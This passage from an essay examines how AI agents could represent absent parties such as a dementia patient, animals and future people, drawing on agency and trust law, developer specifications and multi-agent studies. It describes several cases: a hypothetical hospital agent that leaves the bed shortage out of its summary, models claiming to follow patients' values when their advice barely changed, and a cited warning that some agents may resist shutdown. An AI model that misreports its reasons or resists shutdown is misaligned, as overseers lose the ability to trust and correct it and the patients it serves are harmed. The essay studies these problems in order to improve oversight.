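| After deliberation | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but in all six models the simulated majority favored stopping construction. When asked directly, every model correctly stated what the real panel had recommended. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one did not bring the simulated results meaningfully closer to the real panel's.

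The agents produced varied arguments for both sides, and Jang and colleagues suggest that collecting arguments may be a better use for them than predicting opinion. They add that this use needs its own tests, because surveys record people's preferences but not the arguments they would make.

Researchers could detect these failures because real Koreans had answered the same questions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, similarly notes that researchers can check a model of a single citizen against the preferences that citizen has expressed. No one can survey the people of 2150. Animals' behaviour can confirm a few claims, such as that mink value a pool of water, but a hen has no opinion on farm subsidies to check a model against. A simulation of future people or animals could be as wrong as the Korean one and look just as convincing.

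### Raising a consideration, reporting a view and casting a vote

The warning that green rules might cost small shops money is a consideration, meaning a reason that bears on the decision. The students could test it by looking at the rules and the likely costs, and it would have been just as good if it had come from a textbook. A language model can supply considerations on behalf of anyone, including people not yet born, such as the question of who will pay to dismantle a solar farm in 2070. People in the room can check the point and drop it if it is wrong.

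Reporting a view means telling the group what particular people think. "Local shopkeepers oppose this" is true only if they do, so the evidence has to come from them. When an invented character speaks in the first person, it is harder to tell whether a real person's view is being reported. One of the model's business owners supported a criticism of the students with "From my experience", although the character had no experience. Listeners may give such a remark as much weight as testimony, and researching the policy would not reveal the mistake.

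Giving a model a vote needs still more justification, because a vote counts whether or not the voter has good reasons. It counts because the voter has a right to take part, and even a perfectly accurate prediction does not give a model that right. If invented characters could vote, whoever wrote the model's instructions could win by asking for ten shopkeepers instead of three. The stand-ins in Kochi shared in their group's decision, but each was a group member using their own say, which a model does not have, and the other two members could demand reasons.

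The same distinction applies at a family meeting about the retired teacher. Her agent could raise the risk of another fall, and it could report her view on care homes because it has her recorded instruction. But if it composed a speech in her voice about the home with the free room, her relatives might mistake the model's guess for something she had said. The agent also should not get its own vote.

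Even when a model only raises considerations, someone has to ask which ones it left out. If it presents three characters to speak for absent people, for example, it can give the impression that nobody else is missing. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, warns against using AI as an oracle that narrows the range of futures people imagine while seeming to broaden it. It prefers tools that help people search for precedents or that answer with questions.

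### The case for an imperfect voice

Defenders of these tools can reply that without them, absent people usually have no one speaking for them. A group that hears nothing on behalf of people in 2150 may well act as if they had no objections. Human spokespeople also have to guess, and they bring their own interests. In *Filling the Empty Chair*, a thesis on Rotterdam, Blom argues that digital representatives can keep citizens' perspectives present throughout policymaking, especially those that are easily lost. Blom doesn't expect the representatives to solve the city's democratic problems alone, and thinks their most powerful effect may be to make institutions discuss how they value what citizens know.

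There is also some evidence that models can help report people's views when they have real answers to learn from. Gudiño-Rosero trained several models on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made among 67 policies from the 2022 presidential election. A random sample of the volunteers' answers combined with a model's predictions estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone.

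This is a good defence of raising considerations, and of reporting views where researchers have real answers and have measured the model's errors. It doesn't extend to reporting the views of future people, because researchers have no sample of their answers to start from. A group that has heard nothing from future people at least knows that it hasn't, whereas a convincing invented report may stop it from looking further. An assembly can give future people's interests weight without giving them a vote, for instance by requiring itself to answer each point in writing before it decides, though defenders could still say that denying them a vote gives their interests no weight.

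Organisers may lose little by dropping the invented characters and keeping the points they raised. Some students valued the life stories for making a problem feel real. But the American letters increased empathy without changing what parents supported or gave, and the Dutch characters did not increase empathy. Instead of presenting Tony's speech, the tool could have told the students that sustainability rules might raise costs for local shops and that nobody had yet asked the owners, so that the students could invite one.

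## Who instructs, checks and removes an AI representative

The students in the assembly could ignore Tony because he had no power over their recommendations. When an agent can book beds or spend money, someone has to instruct it, check its work and remove it if it does badly. The beneficiary can rarely fill this role if the agent acts for an absent party.

Suppose the retired teacher falls again, breaks her hip and goes into hospital. The hospital runs its own AI agent, which arranges where patients go when they no longer need hospital care. The hospital is the agent's principal, and the teacher is supposed to be its beneficiary. Arranging the stairlift and night carer she would need at home would take two weeks, but the hospital wants her bed by Friday and the care home has a room. An agent that considered only what the hospital wanted might send her to the care home even if going home would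 be better for her.

Other absent parties face the same gap. A charity whose agent decides how to spend money on gorillas has to please its donors, and a ministry whose agent assesses how motorways will affect people in 2080 has to please today's voters.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economic theory of principals and agents, and the law on people who act for others, to AI. Both treat the principal as the vulnerable party, because the agent knows more and the principal cannot watch everything it does. An absent beneficiary is even more vulnerable, because if the agent obeys the hospital but fails the teacher, the hospital has little reason to complain.

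### Appointment

In law, an ordinary agent acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent's authority generally ends when the principal loses capacity, because she can no longer exercise that control. A competent person can avoid this with a durable power of attorney, a document that names someone to act for her even after she loses capacity. The teacher's software kept paying her bills after her dementia became severe, when a human agent without such a document would have had to stop.

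If she never signed such a document, a court can appoint a guardian, demand reports from him and replace him. A trustee manages property for beneficiaries, who can sue if he misuses it. A dog cannot sue, so many American states let the owner who sets up a pet trust name someone to enforce it, and let a court appoint an enforcer if the owner does not.

| Legal form | Who appoints the representative | Who can enforce the duties | Absent party it could serve |
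|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | The principal | The principal, while competent | None, unless someone else is the principal |
| Agent with a durable power of attorney | The principal, in advance | A court, usually after someone complains | A patient who planned ahead |
| Guardian | A court | The court | A patient who did not |
| Trustee of an ordinary trust | Whoever sets up the trust | The beneficiaries, or someone acting for them | A child or patient with property |
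| Trustee of a pet trust | Whoever sets up the trust | An appointed enforcer | An animal |
| Trustee of a charitable trust | Whoever sets up the trust | Usually the attorney general | People not yet born |

Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the old rule requiring every trust to have identifiable beneficiaries existed to ensure that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee. The law now allows trusts for animals, frozen human remains and, most likely, the upkeep of AI companions. In Crawford's view, the shift towards the wishes of those who set up trusts has displaced people with rights and given trustees too much discretion. Crawford wants stricter duties for these trusts, more oversight, time limits and caps on how much wealth they can tie up.

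Naming an enforcer solves only part of the problem, because the enforcer may gain from neglect. An owner might choose her brother, who inherits whatever money is not spent on the dog and so benefits if the trustee spends too little on vet's bills. Time limits also suit some absent parties better than others. A dog's trust can end when the dog dies, but a 21-year trust for the people of 2100 would end before most of them were born.

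None of these forms makes the AI a guardian or trustee. Kolt describes an apparent consensus that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and the leading American summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The practical question at appointment is therefore which person or organisation is responsible for the software.

Benthall and Shekman (2023) take a similar approach in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has a legal duty of loyalty and care towards another party. They define fiduciary AI as a system that upholds duties its operator already owes. They want designers to establish the legal context and identify the people the system serves before assessing those people's interests. This order matters in the hospital because, if the designers name the hospital as the party the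 system must be loyal to, every later step will favour the hospital, however carefully they carry it out.

Someone must also be able to end the appointment. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, would protect people's right to let AI agents operate their online accounts, provided those people can withdraw permission. The teacher can no longer do this, so a hospital could meet the condition by naming someone outside the hospital who can withdraw permission for her.

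Duties of loyalty fit the ministry's agent less well. Jackson, in *Public and Private Fiduciaries*, points out that private fiduciaries serve identifiable people whose interests a court can establish, while public officials serve a divided population that has to argue about its interests. A judge who enforced private-law loyalty against legislators would end up choosing their policies. Jackson instead looks to corporate law, where shareholders can vote directors out, but future people have no such vote. For the ministry's agent, as for public bodies in Wales, a court could probably do little more than check the procedure.

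### Instructions

The hospital would probably build its agent on a language model whose developer had already trained it to behave in certain ways. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe the behaviour they want from their models.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company hopes its Claude models will have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) dates its release to 21 January 2026 and reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them" (quoted by the news site The Decoder), but also to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic revises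 Claude's constitution with 80 new pages of AI ethics* (2026). Anthropic leaves Claude to balance respect for users' decisions, which points towards the delegate model, with concern for their flourishing, which points towards the trustee model.

In the hospital case, though, the hospital is the operator and a ward manager is the user. The teacher is neither, so these passages protect the manager's choices and flourishing instead of the teacher's.

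People who are not principals get a different kind of protection. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but respects "safety codes that protect others", a comparison that the legal site Lawfare highlights. The company also lists the welfare of non-human beings among the many things Claude should weigh. A safety code requires the contractor to avoid harming the neighbours, but not to ask them what they want. An agent that followed such a code could send the teacher to a safe place where she had always refused to live.

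OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. It combines rules against serious harm with defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that models settle conflicts between instructions through a chain of command, rather than by OpenAI's view of what is good for society. This sensibly limits the company's power, but it leaves the hospital with more of the responsibility for protecting the teacher.

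OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and a model's openness about its limits. None is specifically about people who give no instructions.

The hospital could fill the gap with its own instructions that name the patient as the beneficiary, make her recorded wishes binding unless a particular person overrides them, and forbid the agent to count an empty bed as a benefit to her. This would probably help, since naming animals in the instructions worked well in the farm game.

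### A disputed decision

On Wednesday the hospital's agent recommends the care home. In its summary, it lists the falls, the gas and the broken hip and concludes that the teacher would be safer there, but it doesn't mention the shortage of beds. Her household agent sends the hospital her recorded instruction, and her daughter finally replies to her messages and objects.

Agency law gives the daughter little help, because an agent owes its duty of disclosure to its principal. Kolt discusses a possible remedy, adapted from work by the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. The law would presume that an AI agent had been disloyal unless it could explain how its actions promoted the user's interests. When the agent acts for an absent party, the explanation should concern that beneficiary's interests. If a recommendation also benefits the hospital, the hospital should have to show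 that the recommendation would make sense without that benefit.

A reviewer can test for the hospital's influence more easily with software than with a person, because nobody can rerun a discharge nurse's judgment. She can give the agent the same file with one change, that the ward has twenty empty beds. If the agent now recommends waiting two weeks and sending the teacher home, the hospital's needs decided the case. The reviewer would need to run each version several times, because a model's answers vary. The test would not reveal a bias unrelated to beds, such as a general preference for safety.

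The agent's explanation of its decisions is weaker evidence, because the models in Basu's test claimed to follow patients' values even when their advice barely changed.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would rather limit what software can do than govern it with incentives and penalties. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid. An agent can act on another organisation's computers only through the interfaces that organisation provides, so those interfaces can enforce limits on the agent's authority. They also argue that current work on aligning models neglects loyalty and conflicts of interest.

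Under this approach, the care home's booking system could accept a two-week stay from the hospital's agent but require an independent person's signature for a permanent one. This limit would apply whatever the agent concluded about the teacher. She could leave the ward on Friday, and nobody could give up her house until someone had reviewed the case. Even the short stay would break her instruction, but she could still go home afterwards.

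### Accountability through a third party

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein introduced the idea of surrogate accountability in 2007, for people too weak to penalise the organisations that affect them. Holding an organisation to account takes a standard of conduct, information about what the organisation did, and a sanction if it falls short. Under surrogate accountability, a third party supplies some or all of these on behalf of the people affected. The House of Commons tried to do this for the people of India by impeaching Hastings. Rubenstein considered surrogate accountability second best, and usually worse than accountability to the people themselves.

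How much the third-party reviewer has to do depends on whom it stands in for. The teacher set a standard when she recorded her instruction, so the reviewer only has to check whether the agent met it and impose a penalty if it did not. Animals provide part of a standard through their behaviour. People not yet born provide none, so the reviewer has to set the standard too, and ends up judging the agent's guess about their interests against its own.

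The reviewer also needs a reason to act. The patient's daughter may care about the fees, and the hospital's complaints office answers to the hospital. A court is more independent but acts only when someone brings a case. An inspector funded by a levy on all hospitals, who picks cases at random, would not depend on a complaint from a patient who cannot make one.

Penalties are harder to arrange. As Kolt explains, fines and prison do not deter software that does not value money or freedom. A developer could train an agent to care about its own money, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, and that incentives cannot fix this.

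The penalty therefore has to fall on the hospital or the developer, who can change the agent. It also has to be large enough to compete with their other incentives. If a hospital loses money for every day that a patient waits in a bed but pays nothing for a wrong discharge, it will set up its agent to favor early discharge.

### An agent with a million copies

A human guardian who dislikes private homes might harm a few dozen people. But a million agents could run on one popular model at once, and because they would all have the same leanings, their mistakes would not cancel out.

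Using copies of one agent makes some faults easier to find. If the agent ignores a recorded wish in one case in a thousand, an auditor who checks 3,000 cases at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such error (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). An error by one copy is also a reason to suspect all the others, whereas an error by one human guardian reveals little about other guardians.

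Random checks can miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose the agent ignores recorded wishes only when people wrote them in a minority language. These cases make up 1 percent of the total, and the agent ignores the wishes in 5 percent of them. A random sample of 3,000 cases would include about 30 from this group and only one or two errors, too few to show a pattern. An auditor who checked 3,000 cases from the group would find about 150 errors.

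Both audits depend on comparing the decision with a recorded wish. An auditor of agents acting for future people, who have recorded no wishes, could check only whether the agents had followed their procedures.

Published reasons become less useful as the number of decisions grows. Court opinions help keep judges honest because lawyers read them, but nobody will read a million discharge summaries. Researchers could still search the decisions for patterns, such as a rise in care home recommendations whenever wards are full. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically, so the data should be easy to collect. Hospitals would have to remove patients' private details before publishing it.

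Fixed terms also lose much of their purpose for AI agents. They allow someone with different views to succeed a human commissioner, but the hospital could replace an AI agent with an identical copy. A term would be more useful if it applied to the model and its instructions together. The hospital's approval to use them for this work would lapse after, say, two years, and the developer would have to pass new tests on unpublished cases. A new version of the model should also count as a new appointment, since it might decide differently about a patient whose circumstances had not changed.

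A faulty agent is also hard to remove. Switching off one copy leaves the others running with the same fault, but switching off all of them could leave a million people with no one to arrange their care. Kolt warns that shutting down agents in important roles may cost too much, and that some agents may be able to resist. Hospitals should therefore keep enough trained staff to take over. Otherwise the threat of removal won't be credible, and the agent will be accountable only in having to explain its actions.

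### Separate advocates or one common agent

The hospital's agent serves other patients as well as the teacher, and someone else may need her bed. Each party could have its own advocate, as a child sometimes does in court when the parents are fighting over custody. Alternatively, a single agent could weigh everyone's interests, as trustees do when a trust has several beneficiaries. Benthall and Shekman explain that the law requires these trustees to be impartial, so they may treat beneficiaries unequally but not out of favouritism or self-interest.

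*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements in 77 scenarios where several people wanted a share of something scarce. Either each person had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages, or a single coordinator served everyone. The coordinator got better results for the group in all four settings tested.

In the setting closest to the teacher's, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic. Success meant seeing the urgent patient by a deadline and finding a new appointment for the displaced routine patient. The facts about a patient's urgency arrived either all in one call or over several. The table gives the percentage of successes.

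| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: separate agents | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

Poor communication explains only part of the gap. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5's separate agents failed a patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked a later day to avoid displacing anyone.

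The separate agents did much better when Paliskara and colleagues told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent and Sonnet 5's from 65.3 to 91.8 percent. Coordinators using the same two models had reached 84.3 and 74.2 percent, but without the new instructions, so the result does not show that separate agents would do better in a fair comparison.

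In another setting, agents arranged group meals and travel, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of cases that agent acted before reading it. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1 percent of them and Sonnet 5 in 62.3 percent. Without the block, the reruns succeeded in 45.5 and 30.3 percent of cases.

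Adding agents can also leave many of them idle. In a setting where researchers' agents shared a computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Assigning an advocate to every hen on a farm would therefore probably leave some hens unrepresented.

These are good reasons to let one agent carry out a shared task, but weaker reasons to let it speak for everyone affected, because every person in the tests had made a request and the researchers had decided what counted as success. A coordinator cannot honour a request that nobody made. In the hospital example, the hospital itself would decide how much the teacher's home should count against another patient's wait.

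The hospital could instead divide the work. Its own agent would make the bookings, and the teacher's household agent would act as her advocate, with the right to submit evidence and objections but not to book anything. The booking system would block any hard-to-reverse step until the hospital's agent had read the objections and someone independent had approved it. The advocate should take its instructions from outside the hospital and preferably run on a different model from the hospital's agent, since two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things.

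Animals and future people would need only one advocate for each conflicting interest, so the number of advocates would stay small. One advocate could argue for treating a sick gorilla while another argued for buying land for the next generation.
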